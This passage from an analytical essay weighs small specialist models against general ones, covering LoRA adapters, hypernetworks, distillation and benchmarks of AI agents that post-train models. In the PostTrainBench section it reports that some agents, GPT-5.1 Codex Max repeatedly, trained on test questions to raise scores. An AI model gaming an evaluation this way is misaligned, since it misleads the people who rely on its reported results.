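An adapter can be generated quickly only because somebody has already trained the hypernetwork. Sakana AI describes this training as something developers do once, but it has to be repeated for every new base model. Zhao and colleagues had to train a separate hypernetwork for each of their three base models. *LatentSkill*'s training used eight high-end chips and made ten passes through about 300 million tokens of skill documents, followed by a further stage on the recorded games. When a better base model comes out, the owner must either repeat the training or keep generating adapters for the old model.

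*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to personalize a language model on mobile phones. Prompting needs almost no preparation for each user but gives the slowest responses. Training an adapter for each user gives fast responses but needs the most computing per user, and phones don't have enough memory for it. A hypernetwork, which generates the adapter, gives equally fast responses with little computing per user. However, it needs the most preparation before the first user arrives, partly because training it involves passing errors back through two language models, the one inside the hypernetwork and the one that receives the adapter.

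A hypernetwork that has learned from hundreds of tasks, and that its owner keeps ready for the next one, is itself a general system. It resembles Drexler's broad tile without the long wait, and it fits Ngo's objection about systems that pick up new tasks quickly. For tasks close to its training, waiting time is no longer an argument against specialists, but an organisation that wants these instant specialists must also maintain a broad system to produce them.

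### Adapters trained on examples

Ordinary adapter training begins with collecting examples and choosing settings such as the rank. The model then answers the examples in small batches, and after each batch the software adjusts A and B to bring the answers closer to the correct ones.

Training a specialist can take only minutes of computing. Charakorn and colleagues trained adapters for individual passages on a two-billion-weight model, as a comparison for the hypernetwork Doc-to-LoRA. A larger model wrote questions about each passage, the base model answered them with the passage in its prompt, and the adapter learned to give the same answers without the passage. This took 129 seconds per passage with 20 questions and 631 seconds with 100. More questions helped, but even with 100 the model reached only 65% of its score with the passage in the prompt, compared with 87% for Doc-to-LoRA. The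 researchers expect ordinary training to do better than the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions, but that would take even longer.

The human work usually takes longer than the computing. If labelling one of PayPal's transcripts, with its 18 fields, takes 15 minutes, labelling 219 takes about 55 hours. A first training run may also fail because of poor settings, and each new attempt adds to first-use latency. Thinking Machines Lab has reduced the number of combinations developers need to try. In its experiments, the best learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) was consistently about ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and it barely depended on LoRA's rank.

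In the same experiments, the researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and measured how well they predicted the text of the examples. On small and medium-sized data sets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning with the same number of examples. Once a data set exceeded the adapter's capacity, learning slowed, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. Adapting only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, gave clearly worse results than adapting the layers that process each word separately, even with the same number of trained weights. These tests measured prediction, not success at a job, but a few hundred transcripts are very unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity, so for most companies LoRA shouldn't be what limits quality.

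LoRA also needs only about 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the experiments. The figure makes sense because training has three steps that take similar amounts of arithmetic: computing the answer, passing the error back through the layers, and working out a change for every weight. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third step because W stays fixed. The memory saving is larger. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. A company can therefore often train on hardware similar to what it already uses, without waiting for a cluster. Spreading the work over more chips may help less than with full fine-tuning, because this usually means larger batches, and LoRA learned less well from those in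 some tests.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a general model labels the student's training examples, so nobody has to label them by hand. At PayPal's response times, labeling 2,000 examples, the number in the radiology study's training pool, would take two to six hours one at a time, or a few minutes with 100 running in parallel. Training the student takes additional time. The 631-second runs for Doc-to-LoRA's comparison were also distillation, with the same model as teacher and student, and that time included writing the questions. Each run covered only one passage, so a student learning a whole job will usually take longer.

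In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely, so the model needs no correct answers to copy. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. The lab attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. A score of right or wrong supplies about one bit of information, so 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, which fit in even the smallest adapter, with three million weights.

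This also explains why the method is slow. If each of those 320,000 attempts takes 30 seconds and 1,000 run at once, the attempts alone take almost three hours. Extra hardware can't eliminate the delay, because each round of attempts should come from the model as updated by the previous round. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a broad reasoning model, went through 10,400 rounds. At one minute per round, that would take more than a week.

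*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to avoid most of these attempts. When an agent fails a task, a supervising model writes a diagnosis and some advice. The hypernetwork turns this advice and the original instructions into a new adapter that replaces the old one, and the agent tries again. With a four-billion-weight model, this beat a standard reinforcement learning method on ALFWorld with 4% as many training attempts, and on a simulated shopping site with 10% as many. It works only where a failed attempt is easy to detect and harmless to repeat, which rules out tasks like debt collection, where the system would have to call the same customer repeatedly while it improved.

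### Loading, swapping and answering

A finished specialist must still be loaded into the memory of the machine that will run it. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a rank-8 adapter for all its matrices takes up about 50 megabytes. From a drive that reads one gigabyte a second, the full model loads in 16 seconds and the adapter in 0.05 seconds. This gives adapters an advantage over separate small models when requests are varied. One server can hold a single copy of the base model with many adapters in memory and, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, answer requests for several of them at the same time.

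Adapters add little or nothing to response latency. If a server runs only one adapter, it can add BA to W in advance, and the result is the same size as W. If many adapters share the base model, the server computes each adapter's contribution separately, which at rank 8 adds only about 0.4% more arithmetic for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

Swapping adapters in the middle of a job takes longer. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess everything for each new word. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new adapter can invalidate these results. If the job so far fills 40,000 tokens and the model processes 5,000 tokens a second, each swap adds eight seconds, which is more than the five seconds that a fast specialist saves. Removing an early instruction from a prompt causes a similar problem, but a general model can take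 a new instruction at the end of its prompt without reprocessing the rest. A job that keeps moving between specialists could therefore take longer than it would with one general model, even when every specialist is ready and answers quickly.

Small specialists usually answer single questions faster than general systems because they have fewer weights and shorter prompts. A specialist built on a very large base model benefits only from the shorter prompt, so it will gain much less speed than PayPal's specialist did.

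### First-use latency by method

The times below exclude testing, which may take longer than any of the automated steps. For many tasks, the work in the first four rows and the computing for the trained adapter could fit within a working day if nobody has to label data by hand.

| Method | Delay before the first answer | Data needed for the new task | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or saved skill | Time to write or find the instructions, plus 4–10 seconds at PayPal's response times | Instructions | A running general model |
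| Program | About 10 seconds of writing for a short one (estimate) | An exact rule | A general model that can write code |
| Small classifier | About a minute with parallel labelling (estimate) | A few hundred unlabelled items | A general model and an embedding model |
| Generated adapter | 0.09–0.55 seconds for a document (Charakorn and colleagues); under a second for a task description (Sakana AI) | A description, document or skill | A base model and a hypernetwork trained for it |
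| Trained adapter | 2–11 minutes of computing for one passage (Charakorn and colleagues); days if people label the data (estimate) | Dozens to thousands of examples with answers | A base model and hardware to train it |
| Distilled student | Minutes to hours of labelling (estimate), plus training | Often thousands of unlabelled items | A teacher and a smaller base model |
| Reinforcement learning | Hours to more than a week (estimate) | Tasks that software can score | A base model that sometimes succeeds, and many chips |

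## Can AI agents build the specialist without human experts?

For each new specialist, someone has to choose a method, find data, write the training code and work out why the first attempt failed. If each specialist takes an engineer two weeks, one engineer can build about 25 a year, and an organisation with 1,000 narrow tasks would need 40 engineers to cover them within a year. At that rate, building on request would suit a few large jobs, like PayPal's transcript checks, but not the many small ones. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that each round of training changes which mistakes a model makes, so someone has to diagnose it again and revise the plan.

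Drexler's proposal avoids this bottleneck by assuming that AI systems will do the development work. AI agents can now do much of this work for small models when the goal is a high score on a known test. They do better than the companies that made the models on some narrow targets, but remain well behind them on the hardest targets.

### Ten hours, one chip and no starter code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly. Each agent got a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. The agent could use the internet, but it was given no starter code or training data and had nobody to answer questions. At the end it had to hand in a trained model.

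The four base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), short Python programs (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard), health advice (HealthBench) and function calling (BFCL), in which a model turns a request in everyday language into a correctly formatted command for another program. Pairing each model with each benchmark gives 28 combinations, each of which is in effect a request for one specialist.

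Most of the agents were general models running in ordinary programming products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model edit files and run commands. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python. Before training, Gemma solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent searched the web for coding exercises, wrote a LoRA training script and added a filter to remove exercises that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and scored 28.7%. A last run with 30,000 examples scored 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model calls, plus chip rental. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the length of the first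 run before starting it, but the agent recovered from the mistake without help.

### How good were the specialists?

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all 28 combinations, compared with 7.5% for the base models before training. The makers' own instruction-tuned versions, trained to follow instructions across many kinds of task, averaged 51.1%. These averages give more weight to benchmarks on which the makers' own training gained less.

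The rise from 7.5% to 23.2% overstates what the agents achieved. A base model has learned to continue text, and it often fails a test because it gives its answer in the wrong form. On the science questions, the base models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Rank and colleagues therefore also tested the base models with few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt and involves no training. This raised the overall score to 18.1%, only about five points below the best agent's.

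That entire lead comes from function calling, where models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9%, compared with 1.7% for few-shot prompting. On the other six benchmarks, combined using the same weights, few-shot prompting did slightly better than the best agent. So for most of these 28 requests, a customer in early 2026 would have done about as well by adding a few examples to the prompt.

Agents' clearest wins over the models' makers were also in function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's release scored 67%. On SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91% against 84% for the official version, even though Hugging Face had trained that version to use tools. Rank and colleagues list a third win, on science questions, where an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% and Google's version scored 31%. That benchmark has only 448 questions, so a two-point difference could easily be due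 to chance.

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules, for example by training on test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did this repeatedly on function calling. Any run that the judge model caught received the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run. A later paper, *TrainExplorer* (2026), also supports that figure. It describes a team of cooperating agents and reports an average of 92% on function calling across all four base models, against 85% for the official versions.

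### Why narrow targets favour the agent

Google needed a single model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The agent could spend its ten hours on one benchmark and let the model's other abilities get worse, because nobody tested them.

This target was very narrow. Rank and colleagues used only the part of the function-calling benchmark in which each question describes a function and the model must write one correct call. Much of the difficulty is getting the format exactly right, which a model can learn from examples. Yao and colleagues used a later, broader version of the benchmark, leaving out only its web-search questions, and got the opposite result. Their system raised Qwen3.5-4B-Base from 20% to 35%, but the maker's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%. The two experiments used different base models, so they aren't a controlled comparison,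 but they suggest that an agent's success with "function calling" depends heavily on how broadly the customer defines it.

Competition mathematics is also a narrow target, but no agent in the first study averaged more than 5.0% on it, compared with 29.2% for the official versions. Formatting answers correctly helps little when the model can't solve the problem. Nearly all the agents relied on fine-tuning with example answers, and only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, usually on a small share of tasks. Rank and colleagues expect that closing the gap will require reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

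### One request gets one run

An average over several runs is a poor guide for a customer who orders one specialist. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points across three runs. Scores of 89%, 1.5% and 1.5% would produce close to these figures, and 1.5% is the untrained models' average. Some of the low scores may be penalties for cheating, but those runs would also have left a customer without a usable specialist. Opus 4.6 varied less on the same benchmark, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

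One remedy is to run the job several times. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one good specialist. They can run at the same time on five chips, so first-use latency need not grow. But the customer must be able to tell which of the five specialists, if any, are good.

The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% across all benchmarks in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7% in the open-source program OpenCode, barely above the score with no training. Extra time helped less consistently. Agents averaged 10–12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit.

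### How far have agents come since?

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9% on the original benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best score of 27.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 36.2%.

The current version, 1.2, has six benchmarks and new weights, so its averages can't be compared with the earlier ones. It leaves out function calling, where agents had done best. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, give version 1.2 scores from early November 2026 for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

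| Benchmark | Untrained | Official version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3.3 | 53.3 | 25.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Creative writing | 3.4 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Science questions | 13.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 26.5 |
| School mathematics | 41.9 | 93.8 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 67.9 |
| Health advice | 13.4 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 43.1 | 57.3 |
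| Python programs | 36.6 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Weighted average | 15.5 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 47.8 |

Fable 5.1 built specialists that beat the official model in writing, health advice and Python, and came close in school mathematics. A customer who wanted a specialist in one of these four areas would now have little reason to hire experts just to match the official model. Competition mathematics accounts for 6.9 points of Fable 5.1's remaining 7.5-point deficit. However, each agent column describes six separate specialists, while the official column describes a single model that does all six jobs.

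Qwen3-4B is also a demanding comparison, because its official version is the strongest of the four. Under version 1.1, which kept all seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 trailed the official Qwen3-4B by 23 points but the official SmolLM3-3B by 10. If the official models' scores on each benchmark haven't changed, the four would average about 48.4% under the version 1.2 weights, well below Qwen3-4B's 61.2%.

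### Making a better builder

Researchers have tried to improve the agents by organising their work more carefully and by training the underlying model to do the job.

*TrainExplorer* aims to keep agents from sticking with their first plan. Before any training, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists methods that might suit the task. The agents then change one part of the process at a time, such as the data or the training method, to see what each change does. With this setup, the model GLM-5.2 switched its data source or training objective in 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code. Tests on the smallest base model suggest that both parts help. The average score fell by 5.3 points without the planning and by 3.6 when agents could change several things at once.

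Yao and colleagues focused on agents that misdiagnose why a model fails. In one run, an agent noticed that 4% of a model's answers were cut off and trained the model to write shorter ones, which made it less accurate. Their system, ImproveAnyTask, makes the agent test a suspected cause before training. If the agent suspects the length limit, for example, it can raise the limit and see whether the failed answers become correct.

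The system then estimates whether a proposed set of training examples would help. For each set it computes a gradient, g, which describes how training on those examples would push the weights. It compares g with g_fix, the push that would correct the known errors, and with several "keep" gradients, which represent things the model already does well. The score is

S = cos(g, g_fix) + β · min(0, c)

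where c is the lowest cosine between g and any of the keep gradients, and β sets the size of the penalty. A set scores well if it pushes the weights towards the corrections without pushing against existing abilities. This takes minutes, while a full training attempt takes hours.

Finally, the agent does a trial run of the whole procedure on a small sample. This step mattered most. On six tasks, the full system improved an instruction-tuned model by an average of 11.6 points. The gain fell to 2.4 points without the trial run, 4.5 without the diagnosis step, and 6.6 without the method for choosing a strategy.

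Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained the agent that builds the specialist. They turned published datasets and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, had stronger models attempt them, and kept 324 sessions that used sound methods and produced a better model. Common faults in the discarded sessions included omitting the setting that makes a model stop writing, and trying one recipe after another without reading any failed answers. After training on the kept sessions, a 35-billion-weight Qwen model improved the base model in 26 of the 28 combinations, up from 11.

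Zheng and colleagues did something similar with GLM-5.3 and 350 records of complete experiments. Even a successful experiment contains bad decisions, so they had a model judge each of about 90,000 decisions, and it marked 7.6% as faulty. They kept the faulty decisions in the training data as context but didn't train GLM-5.3 to imitate them. This raised its score by 2.6 points compared with training it to imitate every decision.

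The four studies used different tests, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Model doing the building | Before | After | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrainExplorer* | GLM-5.2, with planning and single changes | 31.7 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with tested diagnoses and rehearsals | 41.3 | 51.9 | 46.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on 324 sessions | 13.1 | 30.0 | 51.1 |
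| Zheng and colleagues | GLM-5.3, trained on 350 experiments | 36.6 | 48.2 | 61.2 |

Only Yao and colleagues' specialists beat the official version on average. The specialists built from the base model beat it on eight of 13 tasks, which included using a computer terminal and answering questions about images. Each agent had up to 24 hours and the equivalent of eight chips, and could use larger Qwen models as teachers. The comparison may also overstate the agents' success. The official version scored 11.5% on a programming benchmark where the untrained base model scored 19.6%, which suggests that the test settings didn't suit it.

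Even this system sometimes fails. When Yao and colleagues started from the official version and asked for a specialist in difficult graduate-level questions, all three attempts in the recorded run failed, and the average score fell from 49.8% to 47.8%. More time can help. On an instruction-following test, the system raised the base model's score from 66.7% to 74.5% within a day and to 85.2% during a 100-hour run. The next attempt in that run lowered the score to 83.0%, so the customer also needs to know when to stop.

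### What a real request leaves out

Rank and colleagues gave every agent a script that scored its model on the target benchmark's own questions. The agent could run the script repeatedly and adjust the model's training to the results, which risks fitting the specialist to those questions. Yao and colleagues guarded against this by showing their agents about 15% of each benchmark and measuring success on the rest, so tuning to the final test can't explain the large gains they found.

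But their agents still had an exact way to score answers, which real requests seldom include. "Check these calls against our rules" doesn't specify whether a caller who says "automated assistant" has disclosed that it is an AI. PayPal relied on people to label the transcripts. An agent could write the labels itself, but if it misread the disclosure rule, it would train the checker on the same mistake and then mark the checker's wrong answers as correct. People still have to decide what counts as a right answer and supply enough examples to test for it. This takes knowledge of debt collection rather than machine learning, so the work still requires an expert but not an engineering team.

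Finding data is another difficulty. School mathematics and Python are among the subjects with the most material on the internet, so the agents in these studies could draw on large public collections of exercises. Gao and colleagues also downloaded suitable datasets in advance. A comparable public collection of debt-collection calls labelled under PayPal's rules probably does not exist. *TrainExplorer* acknowledges a related problem with its library of papers, which may offer little guidance in new or specialized fields.

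### The builder is itself a general system

In most of these experiments, a general model such as Claude or GPT builds the specialist, and the same model can also write a speech or attempt the benchmark questions itself. This changes Drexler's contrast, because a general system now does the work of his slow, broad tile. The practical choice is whether the general model should answer each request itself or spend several hours building a specialist to do so.

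A company that needs a specialist for one task could rent the general system for ten hours, keep the specialist and never use the general system again. An organisation with a steady stream of new tasks would have to keep the general system available, as it would a hypernetwork. General systems that are better at building specialists don't automatically make specialists more attractive, because they may also give better direct answers.

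Part of Drexler's idea still holds. An assignment with one goal, one chip, a ten-hour limit and one finished product fits his definition of a service almost exactly. The model doing the work is general, but the job is bounded, and the set-up doesn't require the model to pursue aims of its own once the time is up.

Gao and colleagues' result also supports him, because it suggests that the builder could be a specialist too. Their trained 35-billion-weight model scored 30.0%, slightly above GLM-5.2 at 29.5% and GPT-5.5 at 27.8%. However, they ran the tests on a weaker chip than the benchmark specifies, and their practice tasks closely resembled the final ones. The model also started as a general model and learned from sessions recorded by stronger ones. And a builder can't be as narrow as a transcript checker. To choose good training examples for health advice, physics or fiction, it has to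 know something about each, as Drexler's translator does.

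## Does a small specialist do its task as well as a general model?

When a task is to choose from a fixed list of answers, a small specialist with enough training examples can match or beat a general model many times its size. The specialist's lead shrinks when the general model is also given examples. In contest mathematics and programming, general models have overtaken systems built for those tasks. Many small specialists also learned their task from a general model, through distillation.

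### Three ways to distil a model

Suppose a small model has to classify the outcome of a debt-collection call as "paid", "promised" or "disputed". For one call, a large teacher gives these outcomes probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The student, early in its training, gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. In the original form of distillation, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

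loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for outcome i and qᵢ is the student's. For this call, the loss is −(0.70 ln 0.50 + 0.25 ln 0.20 + 0.05 ln 0.30), or about 0.948. Its minimum is 0.746, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference, 0.202, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

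An ordinary label would record only that the customer paid, and training on it would push the student's probability for "promised" from 20% towards zero. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises it to 25% instead, so the student also learns that this call looks more like a promise than a dispute.

Developers can make the unlikely outcomes count for more by dividing both models' raw scores by a temperature, τ, before converting them to probabilities. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 54%, 32% and 14%. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss by τ² because softer probabilities would otherwise produce smaller adjustments. Their student models did best at τ = 1, with no softening. For a language model, the outcomes are all the tokens that could come next, and training applies the loss at every token.

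A second method trains the student on text the teacher wrote. This suits customers of commercial models, who often can't see the full probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its large R1 model. If the teacher answers the same question many times, it will write "paid" about 70% of the time, so a large sample of its text carries the same information as its probabilities, though a single answer carries much less.

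The weakness of this method is that it trains the student only on text the teacher would write. The student gets no training in recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes, so if it makes one early, errors can build up over a long answer.

On-policy distillation addresses this by correcting the student's own answers. Each token the student writes is scored ln p − ln q, where p is the probability the teacher gives that token and q is the probability the student gives it. In the example above, writing "disputed" scores ln 0.05 − ln 0.30 = −1.79, a heavy penalty, and writing "paid" scores +0.34. The average over the student's own answers is −0.325, which training tries to raise to zero. Without the minus sign, this average is the reverse KL divergence. It is larger than the earlier 0.202 because it weights each outcome by how often the student chooses it, and the student chooses "disputed"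 far too often.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the scoring with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalized the phrases that led to the error, but not the final wrong answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning would have given one score for the whole attempt, without locating the mistake.

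These detailed corrections save a lot of computing. Alibaba's Qwen team started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab found a similar saving with an eight-billion-weight student that had reached 60% by training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts. The lab extrapolated that the student would have needed about two million such prompts to reach 70%. With on-policy distillation, it reached 70% after about 77,000 more prompts. This took about a ninth of the computing if the teacher-written answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them.

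The method needs a student that can already make a reasonable attempt. It also needs a teacher that can report the probability of text it didn't write, which many commercial services don't offer.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 rounds of training, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. It came close even when it practised on a single problem 5,120 times. This kind of teaching, called distillation, needs less computing largely because reinforcement learning has already found a strategy that works, and the student only has to copy it.

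### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out how the teacher's cost affects the choice. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, starting from random weights. They judged each model by how well it predicted real text, again using a cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. A student's loss, L_S, followed this law:

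L_S = L_T + G · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The researchers fitted the remaining constants to their results. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, so a large enough student with enough text ends up with the same loss as its teacher. G reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

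G = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L̃ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the other letters are again fitted constants. The law predicted results to within about 1%.

As the teacher gets better, L_T falls but G rises. At first the fall in L_T matters more, so the student improves too, but eventually the rise in G matters more and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The best teacher for a very small specialist may therefore not be the strongest model available. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. Some students in the experiments outperformed their teachers.

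A rough calculation shows why the teacher's computing matters. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Training a student with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and having a teacher with eight billion weights process the same text takes another 3.2 × 10²⁰. The combined 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations would be enough to train the student without a teacher on 3.7 times as much text. If the teacher also had to be trained, at 20 tokens per weight, that would take 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, 64 times as many as training the student.

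Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. The budget for the student must also stay below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Given enough computing and text, ordinary training always catches up. If the budget has to cover training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training does better at every budget size.

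A company that wants one specialist is therefore better off distilling from an existing model or training the specialist directly on data than training a teacher for it. This counts against the idea that specialists could make general systems unnecessary. In the example above, 64 students would have to share the teacher before each student's share of the teacher's training compute was no more than the compute used to train the student itself. A teacher that can serve 64 different specialists is already a fairly general model. The exact thresholds don't apply to most requests, because these students were trained on English from scratch, while a company would usually start with a small model already trained on it.

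### Relation extraction

Relation extraction means reading a sentence with two marked names and stating how they are related. For example, a sentence about Headley graduating from Northrop High School should be labeled "educatedAt". In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five models with between 360 million and three billion weights on up to 200,000 examples each. Training a model with under a billion weights took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card.

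They compared the results with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose prompts listed the allowed labels but gave no worked examples. They also trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-base for each benchmark. RoBERTa-base is an older model with 125 million weights that can classify text but not write it. The scores below are average F1 over seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopedia text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relations or reports false ones.

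| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | Two | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | Two | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned for each benchmark | None | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | None | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | None | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.662 |

The half-billion-weight Qwen model beats GPT-5.4 by 13.5 points, but its prompt included two worked examples and GPT-5.4's had none. The version of Qwen trained and tested without examples leads by only two points. RoBERTa and the three-billion-weight Llama each lead by 13 points on equal terms. Specialists therefore do have an advantage on this task, though it is smaller for the smallest language models than the 13.5-point lead suggests.

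The general models had other handicaps. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, the default setting, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected label exactly. One of the seven benchmarks, CoNLL04, hardly tests reading, because the types of the two names, such as a person and an organisation, determine the relation. A lookup table using only those types scores 100%.

The widest gap was on passages from fiction, where the best literary specialist scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. An older general model, GPT-4o, had labelled those passages and invented 90 labels beyond the 48 on the official list. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted the invented labels as "no relation", GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.44, while the specialist's barely changed, at 0.76. On biographies labelled by people, the specialist led by 0.92 to 0.83. A specialist partly learns the habits of whoever labelled its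 data, which is useful if the customer wants those habits but doesn't mean that it understands the text better.

### Giving the general model examples

Small specialists have also beaten general models in some comparisons where the general model was given examples. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of how German news presents climate change, a small trained model scored 0.83 and a general model with eight examples in its prompt scored 0.78. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small trained classifiers matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, whether or not the general models were given examples. But these are older general models, and the specialist in the German study learned from thousands of examples rather than eight.

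Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran a fairer test in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They took 46 test sets from 23 published papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice, rating and yes-or-no questions about any text. Jev is a general system for classification, but it returns only a probability for each answer, so it can't reason through a problem in writing.

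Given only a written question, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets. Those 12 included all eight sets where that method hadn't learned from the task's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had.

The most common reason for falling short was that annotators had followed a rule the label's name didn't reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even without a call to violence. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150.

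Šuppa and Kopčan then gave several methods the same 500 labelled examples, plus a further set for choosing between versions, in 13 comparisons where Jev had fallen short. Over four rounds, a language model reviewed the mistakes and rewrote Jev's questions, and a simple statistical model learned to convert Jev's answers into labels. Some of the questions also included eight similar labelled examples. The table shows how much of the gap between Jev's first score and the published method's score each approach closed.

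| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Comparisons in which it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev with improved questions | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Small trained classifier | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a LoRA adapter | 97% | 6 of 13 |

Given the same examples, the small specialist did about as well as the general system. Their average scores were equivalent to within two points, excluding one test set on which training was unstable. The most accurate system was a specialist with 27 billion weights, which clearly beat the small classifiers in nine comparisons and clearly lost in none. So training on the task improved accuracy. Using a small model reduced it somewhat, but small models are faster and cheaper to run.

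The published methods usually had far more than 500 labels, which gives specialists another way to outperform a general model. The results also depend on the choice of tasks, and Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many they expected to be hard for Jev.

Some general models now outperform small specialists without being given any examples. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of social media posts, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 at detecting anxiety. The best small classifier, trained for the task, scored 0.831, and a fine-tuned model with three billion weights scored 0.812. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, scored 0.806. But when the researchers removed keywords from the posts, Luna's score fell to 0.720 and the small classifier's fell to 0.702. The classifier lost its lead over Luna because it had relied more heavily on those keywords.

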